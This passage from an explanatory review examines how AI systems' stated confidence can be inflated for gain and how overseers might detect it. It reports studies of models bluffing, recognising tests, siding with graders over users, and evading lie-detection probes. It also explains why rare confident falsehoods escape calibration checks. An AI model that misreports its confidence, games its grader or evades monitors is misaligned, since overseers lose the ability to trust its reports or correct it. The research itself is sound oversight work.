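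With p = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, the best report is 0.7. It earns −0.29 + 0.28 = −0.01, while the honest report earns −0.25 + 0.20 = −0.05. The model still gains from exaggerating when λ is small, because the penalty for a slight exaggeration is tiny. Reporting 0.51 instead of 0.50 worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0001 but gains 0.004 from the higher report. At λ = 1, the best report is 1, even though the true probability is 0.5. If the model gains from seeming less able than it is, λ is negative and the same rule pushes the report below p.

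Other proper scoring rules change the amount. Under the log score, the same model should report about 0.60. Damani and colleagues' extra reward for being right makes no difference, because it does not depend on the stated confidence.

If the overseer knows λ, correcting for it is easy. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) point out in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that under the Brier score a constant incentive shifts every report by the same amount, so a reader can subtract it (except where reports have hit the ceiling of 1). Boutilier's remedy, a payment that cancels the expert's interest in the decision, also requires knowing that interest. For a decision maker who knows it only roughly, Boutilier derives limits on how far the expert will misreport, but truthful reports are no longer guaranteed. A developer can look up λ when it is part of the training reward, but a λ that comes from a misaligned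 model's own objective appears nowhere in the developer's code. The formula also assumes that the score is still part of the model's objective. If the score drops out after training, only the λr term remains, and the best report is always 1.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of the formula. It adds that, under fairly broad conditions, ordinary training on such a reward settles on inflated reports even if the model does not know p or plan anything. The same incentive can therefore produce either a trained habit of inflating reports or a report chosen for its effect. Removing the incentive from the reward and retraining should help with the habit, but it does nothing about an objective the model has already acquired.

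### A bar at 70%

An overseer may let a system act alone when its stated confidence reaches a threshold, and require it to ask permission otherwise. Lovén and Tarkoma work through a case in which the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the model in Brier score units. If an action's chance of success is p, raising the report from p to a threshold t worsens the model's expected Brier score by (t − p)², so the model will do it whenever the threshold is less than 0.3 above p. With the threshold at 0.4, an action with an 11% chance of success is approved. Setting the threshold at 0.7 limits approval to actions with a chance of 40% or more, as the overseer intended.

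The overseer can thus make the right decisions from inflated reports. But every action with a true chance between 0.4 and 0.7 gets the same report of 0.7, so no subtraction can recover the actual probability. Someone might need that probability to decide, for example, how much insurance to buy.

The bar also has to match the value of approval. If approval is really worth 0.25, a bar at 0.7 lets through actions with a 20% chance. If it is worth more than 0.36, no bar can keep out actions with a chance just below 40%, because claiming certainty about them adds barely more than 0.36 to the model's expected penalty. Under the log score, the penalty grows without limit as a report approaches 1, but the overseer still has to know what approval is worth to set the bar.

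Lovén and colleagues conclude that if a system's confidence in some of the most useful actions is below the bar for acting without permission, it cannot always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and avoid asking. It must sometimes ask permission, exaggerate its confidence, or choose a safer but less useful action. They tested five hypotheses in 540 variations of an experiment that samples several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The results supported all five, as did a repeat of the experiment with two more model families.

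### Ten answers in ten thousand

Steady inflation of stated confidence is fairly easy to detect when the answers can be marked. About 150 marked answers are enough to detect an inflation of 0.2 with error rates of at most 5%, according to Lovén and colleagues' bound. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the inflation, so detecting an inflation of 0.02 could take about 15,000.

A model with something specific to gain has no need to inflate everything. Suppose it answers 10,000 questions honestly except for ten, where it gives a false answer with a confidence of 0.99. Each of these can add at most 0.99 to the total gap between confidence and accuracy, so together they raise the expected calibration error by at most

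10 × 0.99 / 10,000 ≈ 0.001

The best calibration error in Damani and colleagues' experiments was 0.03, thirty times as large. The average Brier score also worsens by only about 0.001, and the increase may even be zero. If 1,000 answers carry a confidence of 0.99, a calibrated model gets ten of them wrong, and a calibration test cannot distinguish ten accidental errors from errors on the ten answers that mattered most for the model's goals.

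Spot checks do little better. A reviewer who marks 200 of the 10,000 answers at random has an 18% chance of seeing any of the ten, and would have to mark about 2,600 for a 95% chance. Even finding one would not show that the model misreported its confidence, because honest models also make confident mistakes. Checking the highest-stakes answers is a better use of the same effort, provided the overseer and the model agree on which those are.

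An agent can also pass a calibration test by always reporting its average success rate, like the model that reported 0.6 every time. Lovén and colleagues therefore compared each report with the true probability of success on that task. Researchers can estimate this probability in a laboratory by repeating the task, but they can rarely do so once an agent is deployed.

### When the test looks like a test

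A calibration test also assumes that a model which is right on 80% of test questions at a confidence of 0.8 will be right about as often at that confidence in use. This assumption often fails for reasons unrelated to the test, as when a car trained to drive in San Francisco is used in a Boston winter. But if a system can recognise a test and adapt to it, the difference between test and use depends on the testing itself, and a larger test only gives a more precise estimate of how the system behaves when tested. Shah and colleagues compare the problem to defending a computer network against people. They note that AI systems, by contrast, are often built on the assumption that their environment stays the same.

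Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, prove that an average score cannot reveal a difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use. Their argument also applies to confidence. One model might be perfectly calibrated in tests and overconfident by 20 points in use, while another is overconfident by 10 points everywhere. Averaged over equal numbers of test and real questions, both are overconfident by 10 points. On test questions alone, the first model looks better. Only a comparison between the two settings can distinguish them, and the questions that imitate real use must be realistic enough that the model doesn't respond to them as tests.

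There is good evidence that current models can recognise many tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Models mention being tested less often than they show internal signs of recognising it. In one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7, about 9% of transcripts contained such a remark. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate of these remarks in its own tests, and treats it as a lower bound on test recognition, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

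It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments with mixed results. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often the model took covert actions. In another, similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The effect may be larger for conduct that a tester would obviously disapprove of than for ordinary answers. Stating 0.99 confidence in a false answer could be either kind of behaviour, depending on whether the model predicts that anyone will check it.

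A September 2026 update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advises readers to weigh that absence alongside the findings on test awareness and the limits of monitoring.

### Promises and graders

Training can also teach a model to attend to its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. A model that does what its developers intend and one that does whatever the grader rewards will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic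 grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers put these claims in training documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied. Preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. In a separate comparison, training the open-weight model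 gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These checkpoints are not finished products, and Højmark and colleagues did not measure stated confidence. The result is still relevant because a calibration reward also comes from a grader. On questions with an answer key, a model that states its true probability will give the same number as one that states whatever earns the most reward. The two may differ when the key is wrong, when human reviewers accept some false answers, or when nobody is grading. More training of the same kind cannot distinguish them, since both already earn full reward. A researcher could adapt the experiment by teaching one copy of a model that the grader rewards boldness and another that it rewards accurate confidence, and comparing their reports on the same questions.

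Even this method has limits, because models sometimes recognised the experiment. In examples the team selected, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, and GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test. OpenAI calls reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task "metagaming". It considers metagaming harmless in itself but a precondition for getting around safeguards, and warns that it may disappear from a model's written reasoning as training continues.

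### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies the stated confidence of an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. The user can instead do the task herself, which takes effort but always works. If success is worth 10 to her, her effort is equivalent to a fee of 4 and the agent charges 1, she should delegate whenever the agent's chance of success is above 70%. The agent knows whether its chance on each task is high or low and reports one or the other.

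The user does not know how able the agent is, or whether it is honest and always tells the truth or strategic and maximises its fees. She learns about both from its record, but only when she delegates. Nobody scores the reports, so only the risk of losing her trust can restrain a strategic agent.

Honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which neither side would gain by departing). Suppose every agent reported honestly and the user knew it. She would take a high report to mean a good chance of success, so she would blame any failure on bad luck. An agent with a poor chance would then gain by reporting high, because it could collect the fee and keep its reputation even if it failed. The proof covers a two-round game, in which reports can be truthful only when they don't affect what the agent earns.

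Concern for future fees reduces bluffing but does not end it. If the user would stop trusting the agent after one failure, a sufficiently patient agent bluffs on only some of its hard tasks, and more patience does not lower that rate. An agent can also gain by understating its confidence, because a rejected agent reveals nothing about its ability, but only if the user thinks that honest agents are in the minority.

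Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent, which earned fees from delegation. They told the model its true chance of success on each task, so poor self-knowledge could not explain a false report. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks where its chances were good and on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. The experiment shows that a model will misreport its confidence when its assigned role rewards doing so, but leaves open whether a model would develop such a motive on its own.

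The model's own estimates of its earnings suggest that it chose many of these reports for their effect. When it estimated that one report would earn more than the other, it chose that report 95% of the time. In states where the theory predicts that a strategic agent would always bluff, the model bluffed 72% of the time. One reason is that it predicted the user would accept a high report only 68% of the time, when she was certain to accept it.

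Some of the bluffing is harder to explain as an attempt to earn more. The team tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the agent's patience, and in 36 of them the report could not affect the agent's earnings. The model bluffed on at least half of its hard tasks in 75 of the 100 combinations, so it did this in at least 11 of those 36. It may have misjudged the user there too, or it may have been playing the role of a salesman.

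In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice maths questions and had to judge how likely it was to be right. The researchers compared its confidence in the game with its confidence when they asked it directly.

| Measure | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence on right answers minus wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
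| Accuracy when confidence was 0.90 or higher | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The first column shows that the model was already overconfident, through error or habit, when it had nothing to gain. The difference between the columns shows that the incentive doubled this overconfidence. The second row matters more to a user. If the incentive had only added a constant to every report, the user could have subtracted it, but the incentive also halved the gap in stated confidence between right and wrong answers.

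Arghal and colleagues measured the harm from this misreporting by applying the reporting rule from the first experiment to their two-round game. A user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of what she would have gained by delegating to an honest agent. About 71% of that loss came from information that the reports no longer contained, so no amount of scepticism could recover it. A user who knew exactly how the agent misreported could avoid the rest of the loss, which was roughly a fifth of the gains from an honest agent.

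### Willing to defend it

Another approach is to ask the model a question that it has less reason to answer falsely. A single confidence figure can mix how likely the model rates an answer to be true with how firmly it would stand behind that answer. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) asks for the two separately, calling the first belief and the second commitment. The model reports both numbers itself, so neither directly measures its internal state.

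When three open-weight models were instructed to give false answers, their average belief in those answers stayed between 0.05 and 0.12, while commitment ranged from 0.21 to 0.52. Telling the models to report the highest confidence they could justify raised commitment further. For Qwen3-32B on one set of ethical dilemmas, commitment rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while belief fell from 0.07 to 0.05. Commitment is also more closely related to persuasiveness than belief is. Human readers who saw two deceptive answers to the same prompt, without their scores, said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment in 78% of comparisons.

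Lies that a model is instructed to tell are of limited interest, since the developer already knows about them. Two of the benchmarks, DeceptionBench and MASK, put models under pressure or give them conflicting motives, which leads to some deceptive answers without any instruction to lie. A second model flagged attempts to mislead, based on each answer, the reasoning behind it and the correct response. With a neutral prompt, it flagged 47% of Qwen's answers on DeceptionBench and 27% on MASK. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the rates were 57% and 22%.

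Low reported belief separated the flagged answers from the rest with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.88. For Qwen, low belief had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86, while low commitment had 0.73 and 0.72. The low belief did not depend entirely on the original conversation. When the researchers showed Qwen and GLM their own answers again in a new conversation, average belief was between 0.16 and 0.56 for flagged answers and about 0.8 for the others.

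Part of this success probably comes from the monitor telling wrong answers from right ones. It rarely flagged an answer that agreed with the correct response, so most flagged answers were false, while many unflagged ones were true. A model that is honestly unsure will also report low belief. The score is therefore a reason to look more closely at an answer, but it does not show why the answer is wrong.

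It is also a weak filter when deception is rare. An AUROC of 0.88 corresponds roughly to catching 80% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 20% of honest ones. In the earlier case of ten false answers in 10,000, it would flag eight of the false answers and about 2,000 honest ones, so a reviewer would have to check about 250 flagged answers to find each deceptive one. This problem doesn't show up on the benchmarks because a large share of their answers are deceptive.

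The method also fails if the model reports believing its false answers, as Asad and colleagues found in some models trained to answer falsely. Two of these models reported an average belief of about 0.85 in their false answers, and for one of the two, neither belief nor commitment identified the false answers much better than chance. Such a model might have come to treat the falsehood as true, or it might also be misreporting its belief. The reported numbers fit either explanation.

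In these experiments, the models gained nothing from reporting a high belief. Instructing them directly to claim maximum confidence hardly changed the belief they reported, which is encouraging, but an instruction is a weaker pressure than a reward. If an overseer blocked every answer with low reported belief, a model that gained from getting its answers through would also gain from reporting a higher belief. The calculation that turned 0.5 into 0.7 would then apply to the reported belief too.

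## Can a model's internal activations show doubt that it does not state?

Training normally rewards a model only for what it writes, so its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, are a different kind of evidence from the confidence and belief it reports. If a model writes that it is 95% sure while its activations resemble those it produces when it guesses, a probe might reveal the difference.

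### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe that predicts whether answers are right takes four steps:

1. Ask the model a few thousand questions and record its activations at one layer and one token, such as the last token of each answer. In a model with 7 billion weights, this is typically a list h of 4,096 numbers.
2. Mark each answer as right (1) or wrong (0).
3. Fit a logistic regression, which finds a list of weights w and a constant b that bring 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) as close as possible to the marks. A total w·h + b of 0 means a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 means 0.88.
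4. Test the probe on questions it has not seen.

The trained probe has 4,097 parameters. The model already computes the activations h as it writes, so scoring an answer adds about 4,000 multiplications to the billions the model performs for each token. Semantic entropy requires generating ten more answers. An overseer with access to the activations can therefore run a probe on everything a model writes, but companies rarely give outsiders that access.

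### Doubt before the first word

Marking answers as right or wrong is often the step that takes the most work. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoided it by using the model's consistency as the label. They sampled ten answers to each training question, computed their semantic entropy, and sorted the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups. They then trained a probe to predict the group from the activations of a single answer, so the ten samples are needed only for training.

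These probes separated high from low entropy with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95. They did almost as well with activations from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so a system could use them to decide whether to look up a fact before answering. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had been trained only on questions without passages.

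When the test questions came from the training datasets, the semantic entropy probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as probes trained on correctness labels. On datasets that neither kind of probe had seen, the semantic entropy probes did better by 2 to 11 AUROC points, though sampling ten answers still worked best. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's activations represent its own uncertainty more directly than they represent correctness, which depends on the outside world. A probe trained on correctness labels may instead learn which topics in the training set were hard.

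A semantic entropy probe, like semantic entropy itself, misses wrong answers that the model gives consistently. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a probe trained on answers marked right or wrong also did not detect these errors in two families of reasoning models, though it was far better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. Such a probe could in principle detect them, because its training labels would count consistent but incorrect answers as wrong.

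Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, recorded activations while a model judged its own answer. On TriviaQA, their probe had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 across four small models, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy. They also tried a Bayesian method on multiple-choice questions. Bayes' rule has an exact solution for linear regression with a Gaussian prior, so they could fit one set of regressions on questions the model got right and another on questions it got wrong. Each regression predicts a layer's activations from the layer before. A new question counts as doubtful if the second set of regressions fits its activations better.

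This method raised the AUROC, compared with using the probability of the chosen answer, from 0.65 to 0.83 for one model and from 0.74 to 0.77 for another, and by at most 0.005 for the other two. A probe on the raw activations did almost exactly as well, so the Bayesian step added very little. The posterior also covers only the small regressions, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

#### Knowable and unknowable words

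Activations might also help to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues proved that scores computed from a model's distribution over answers cannot separate the two, but activations contain more information than that distribution.

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, used a larger model to judge which of a smaller model's uncertain tokens were knowable. Only one continuation is likely after "Vänern is the largest lake in", for example, whereas "Vänern is" could continue in many ways. They selected tokens at which a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was unsure, with an entropy between 2 and 3 bits. They labelled a token knowable if a model with 30 or 65 billion parameters was nearly certain of it, and unknowable if the larger model was about as unsure as the small one.

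A linear probe on the small model's activations distinguished the two kinds of token with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.94 on new Wikipedia articles, while the best threshold on its entropy reached only 0.54. The same probe, trained only on Wikipedia, scored 0.79 to 0.88 on code, parliamentary proceedings and question-and-answer forums. The test was easier than real use because it left out tokens on which the larger model was moderately sure. Including them lowered accuracy on Wikipedia from about 85% to 75%.

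Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that a probe predicted a model's error less accurately than the model's entropy did. Ahdritz and colleagues probably got a different result because they restricted each test to tokens with similar entropy, which left entropy little to contribute. A probe may therefore be more useful alongside entropy than in place of it. Ahdritz and colleagues' labels also depend on what the larger model has learned. If neither model has learned a treaty's date, the date is labeled unknowable, like the result of a coin toss.

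### Away from the training questions

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. They measured how much average answer quality rises as the most doubtful answers are discarded, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. These are the results for a simple probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

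| Training data | Probe, short answers | Sequence probability, short answers | Probe, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training questions | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, from the same task and others | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 |

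Sequence probability requires no training, so its score is the same in every row. On short answers, only one of the eleven supervised methods beat it outside the training distribution. That method, which uses sequence probability as an input, scored 0.59 under the mildest shift. On long answers, sequence probability was no better than chance, and the probes were hardly better outside their training data. Part of the probe's decline on short answers is due to how the answers were graded. Its score fell from 0.63 in the first row to 0.32 in the last, but only from 0.68 to 0.45 when a language model did the grading.

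Training a new probe on the new data restored good performance, so the activations still contained the information, but their relation to correctness had changed. Doubt about a trivia answer may move the activations in one direction and doubt about a summary in another, and a probe measures only the direction it learned. A developer who has answers from the new task marked right or wrong can retrain the probe, but warnings are most valuable on tasks that have no marked answers.

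This is compatible with Kossen and colleagues' better results on unseen questions, because they tested only a mild shift. All their datasets were question answering, and they trained on every dataset except the one tested. Similarly, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes transferred reasonably well between datasets in one domain but not consistently from factual questions to mathematics. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), whose full title includes the answer "mostly not", cites earlier researchers who found that probes failed to transfer between very different tasks and concluded that language models have several separate representations of truthfulness.

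A probe that ranks answers well may still give poorly calibrated probabilities. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 0.341 on medical statements. Rescaling the probe's outputs using labeled examples reduced the error to 0.135, which is still high for medical use.

Probes more complex than linear ones have had mixed results. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that small neural networks ranked trivia answers better than linear probes did on all three models tested. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, with only 600 training examples, such networks overfitted and were much worse calibrated than linear probes.

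### The diamond and the camera

A probe trained on human labels can also learn the labelers' mistakes. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered a model that has information that the people who label its training data lack. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions and carries out the series whose predicted video people would like best. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. To predict that video correctly, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations, even if it does not intend to mislead anyone.

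A developer could train a reporter, which reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People would supply the correct answers in cases simple enough for them to judge. The trained reporter could be a direct translator, which puts what the system represents about the diamond into words, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so they have the same training loss. Their answers differ when the video fools people, and those are the cases where the developer needs the reporter.

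The same ambiguity affects a probe for confidence. Suppose a model's activations encode the treaty's correct date, 1648, but its reviewers use a reference book that gives 1658. If the model answers 1658, a translator would give the answer a low probability of being true, while a simulator would give it a high one because the reviewers will accept it.

Training favours the simulator if the reviewers' mistakes are predictable. Suppose reviewers wrongly accept 20 false answers out of 1,000 and mark the rest correctly. A simulator that assigns a probability of 0.99 to every mark the reviewers gave has an average log loss of 0.01. A translator that assigns 0.99 to the correct mark for every answer assigns only 0.01 to the 20 wrong marks, so its average loss is 0.10. Leaving out every question on which reviewers might err makes the losses equal again, but training then favours neither model.

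Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that training would find the translator anyway, since the system has already inferred what is happening and the reporter would only have to express it. A linear probe has the further advantage of being too simple to simulate a reviewer by itself. However, a language model learns from text people wrote, so it probably already represents what people believe, and a probe could pick up that representation instead.

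The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the system's internal state, because a human simulator ignores most of that state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video. Its answers vary with the internal state but do not describe it.

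Semantic entropy probes do not learn from reviewers, so they avoid this problem, but they still miss consistent errors.

### Told to lie and trained to lie

The closest evidence on whether a probe can find what a model knows but does not say comes from lie detection experiments. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) had a model process the same factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive, then trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart. Because the statements were identical, the difference in activations came from the instruction. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies in a role-playing test, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code set this threshold using individual tokens instead of whole answers. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

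Cooney and colleagues also compared lies that models tell on instruction with lies they tell because of their training. For the instructed lies, they used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For the trained lies, they built 13 model organisms, models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. One was trained to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When it translated a first-person sentence into French, it used feminine forms.

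The table shows median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it reads | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
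| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of yes and no on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the decline comes from the thresholds. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC fell less sharply, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked many lies above honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary chats was in the wrong place. When the researchers instructed an ordinary model to keep the same secret about gender, this probe scored 0.50, so it could not detect this kind of lie even without the training, and the training is not the only cause of the decline. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, so its decline probably does come from the training.

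A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. The test gave this method an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the reasoning openly mentioned the secret. On instructed lies, all the detectors tended to work better on more capable models, across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. Nobody yet knows whether they also work better on more capable models for trained lies.

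#### What the probes had learned

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, give one reason why probes transfer badly. A probe trained on instructed lies can succeed by detecting the instruction, or by detecting whether the model is complying with it. They asked models to play characters such as a flat-earther and tested eight earlier probes on the false answers. Most did well when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. When both the true and the false answer followed the same flat-earther prompt, the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and the Did-You-Lie probe from 0.90 to 0.33.

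In another test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer obeyed it. Seven of the eight probes ranked the false answers as more truthful. The eighth got most of them right, but it had ranked answers backwards in the original role-playing test.

The team then trained a new probe on simple facts, with added examples in which the prompt demanded the wrong answer. It scored 0.98 in both versions of the role-playing test on Llama 3.3 70B. This considerable improvement came from changing only the training data, and it held for characters the probe had never seen. However, the new training data covers only the confounds the team thought of. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all three of their tests for confounds almost perfectly but still scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

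A probe with a high AUROC, like low reported belief, can still be a weak filter when lies are rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 57% of the deceptive runs when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% when the threshold was set to flag 1%. At the 1% threshold, an overseer looking for ten false answers among 10,000 would find about two of them, along with 100 false alarms. The probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of Gemini's actions, so it could detect evidence of deception in the transcripts but had no access to information in Gemini's own activations that was missing from them.

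### Training against the probe

A developer with a working probe might penalise the model whenever the probe signals a lie. The model can reduce the penalty by lying less, or it can keep lying while its activations shift so that w·h falls. The probe reads only one of 4,096 directions, so the network can still represent in the other 4,095 that the answer is false. If false answers earn reward, shifting the activations avoids the penalty and keeps the reward. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that training with a lie detector can lead to either outcome.

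Selection can have the same effect without an explicit penalty. Suppose a training recipe always produces a deceptive model, and a probe catches 80% of such models. A developer who discards each model the probe catches and trains another will need five attempts on average to get one that passes, and that model will be deceptive.

Keeping a second probe out of training helps only if it measures something different from the first. Two probes fitted to the same examples may well find similar directions, and then a change that makes one inaccurate will probably make the other inaccurate too. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* fine-tunes a model to state the probe's score as its confidence, which creates a similar problem. The fine-tuning makes the probe's information available to users who cannot see activations, but agreement between the probe and the stated confidence is then no longer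 independent evidence that either is right.

Cooney and colleagues did not train any model against their detectors, but they consider doing so an important next step. They also warn that a capable model might recognise a test of lie detectors and tell easily detected lies, saving subtler ones for later.

### When the model believes it

At best, a probe shows what the model represents. If the model learned the wrong date for a treaty from its training text, say 1658, its activations when it writes that date may look the same as when it states a fact. The model then has no hidden doubt to detect, and a lie probe that doesn't flag the answer is working correctly.

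This also makes lie detectors hard to test. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training might instead have made it believe the claim or repeat it by reflex. They reviewed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so a detector that found no lies in them may have been right.

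For their own models, they checked whether the secret belief affected behaviour in situations outside the training data, as with the French translation. Models trained to hold a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of such cases for one base model and 78% for the other. But any such check is itself a form of lie detection. A researcher can label an answer as a lie only if the model reveals its real belief somewhere, so a model that hides a belief everywhere can't be included in the test set.

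Researchers might be able to use a probe to explain why some models in Asad and colleagues' study reported high belief in their false answers, but only if they had already validated the probe on similar models whose real beliefs they knew.

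## Would a posterior or an ensemble catch a model with the wrong goals?

A probe looks for hidden goals inside one model. A developer could instead keep many candidate models, as a posterior or an ensemble does, and watch for disagreement between them. Suppose one candidate assistant does what its developers intend. Another behaves identically until it gains access to a company's bank account, and then sends the money elsewhere. If no training example involves such access, both candidates give the training data D exactly the same probability. Bayes' rule then gives

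P(waiting | D) / P(well-meaning | D) = 1 × P(waiting) / P(well-meaning)

where 1 is the likelihood ratio. Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 are still 1 to 1,000 after a trillion tokens. Unlike the extra flips in the coin example, extra data do nothing to the odds here.

The candidates disagree once they have access to the account, so a developer who still has both kinds could notice the difference. The developer has to compare them while the system is in use, before an action takes effect, because tests without that access show no disagreement. The developer must also have sampled both kinds. If models with the intended goals make up 1% of the posterior, ten samples will miss them about 90% of the time. A Gaussian approximation around one trained solution may well contain only one kind.

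### Planning for the worst plausible world

There is a line of theory on what a system should do about hypotheses it can't rule out. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that learns from rewards and can hand any decision to a human mentor. It has a posterior over world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that follow each action. At each step the agent does the following:

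1. It takes its most probable world-models, in order, until together they hold more than a share β of the posterior, such as 95%.
2. For every possible plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of those models. It picks the plan for which this worst case is best.
3. It estimates the reward from letting the mentor act, using one world-model and one model of the mentor drawn at random from its posteriors.
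4. It defers to the mentor if that estimate beats the worst case by more than a random margin, or if the worst case is zero.

The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. The designers don't have to know what E is, provided that a program in the agent's model class could detect it. The agent's world-models include the true world, μ, and a model μ_E that matches μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. While E has not happened, both models give every observation the same probability, so the ratio c of their weights never changes. The odds of a waiting assistant stay fixed for the same reason. If μ_E is among the models in step 1, any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero, and the agent picks another plan or defers.

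The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior weight of the true world. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, getting this below 1% takes a β above 0.9999999, so the agent has to plan around extremely improbable worlds.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. Both results hold only in the limit, and Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bound for such general environments, some of which contain traps that no later action can undo.

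In this scheme, the mentor acts in the agent's place rather than just approving its plan. This helps because a person may not recognise a complicated plan as dangerous, but would be unlikely to follow it by accident when acting alone.

### Acting only where the candidates agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies a similar idea to a system that imitates a person, the demonstrator. The system has a posterior over models of the demonstrator. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns to it, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to act.

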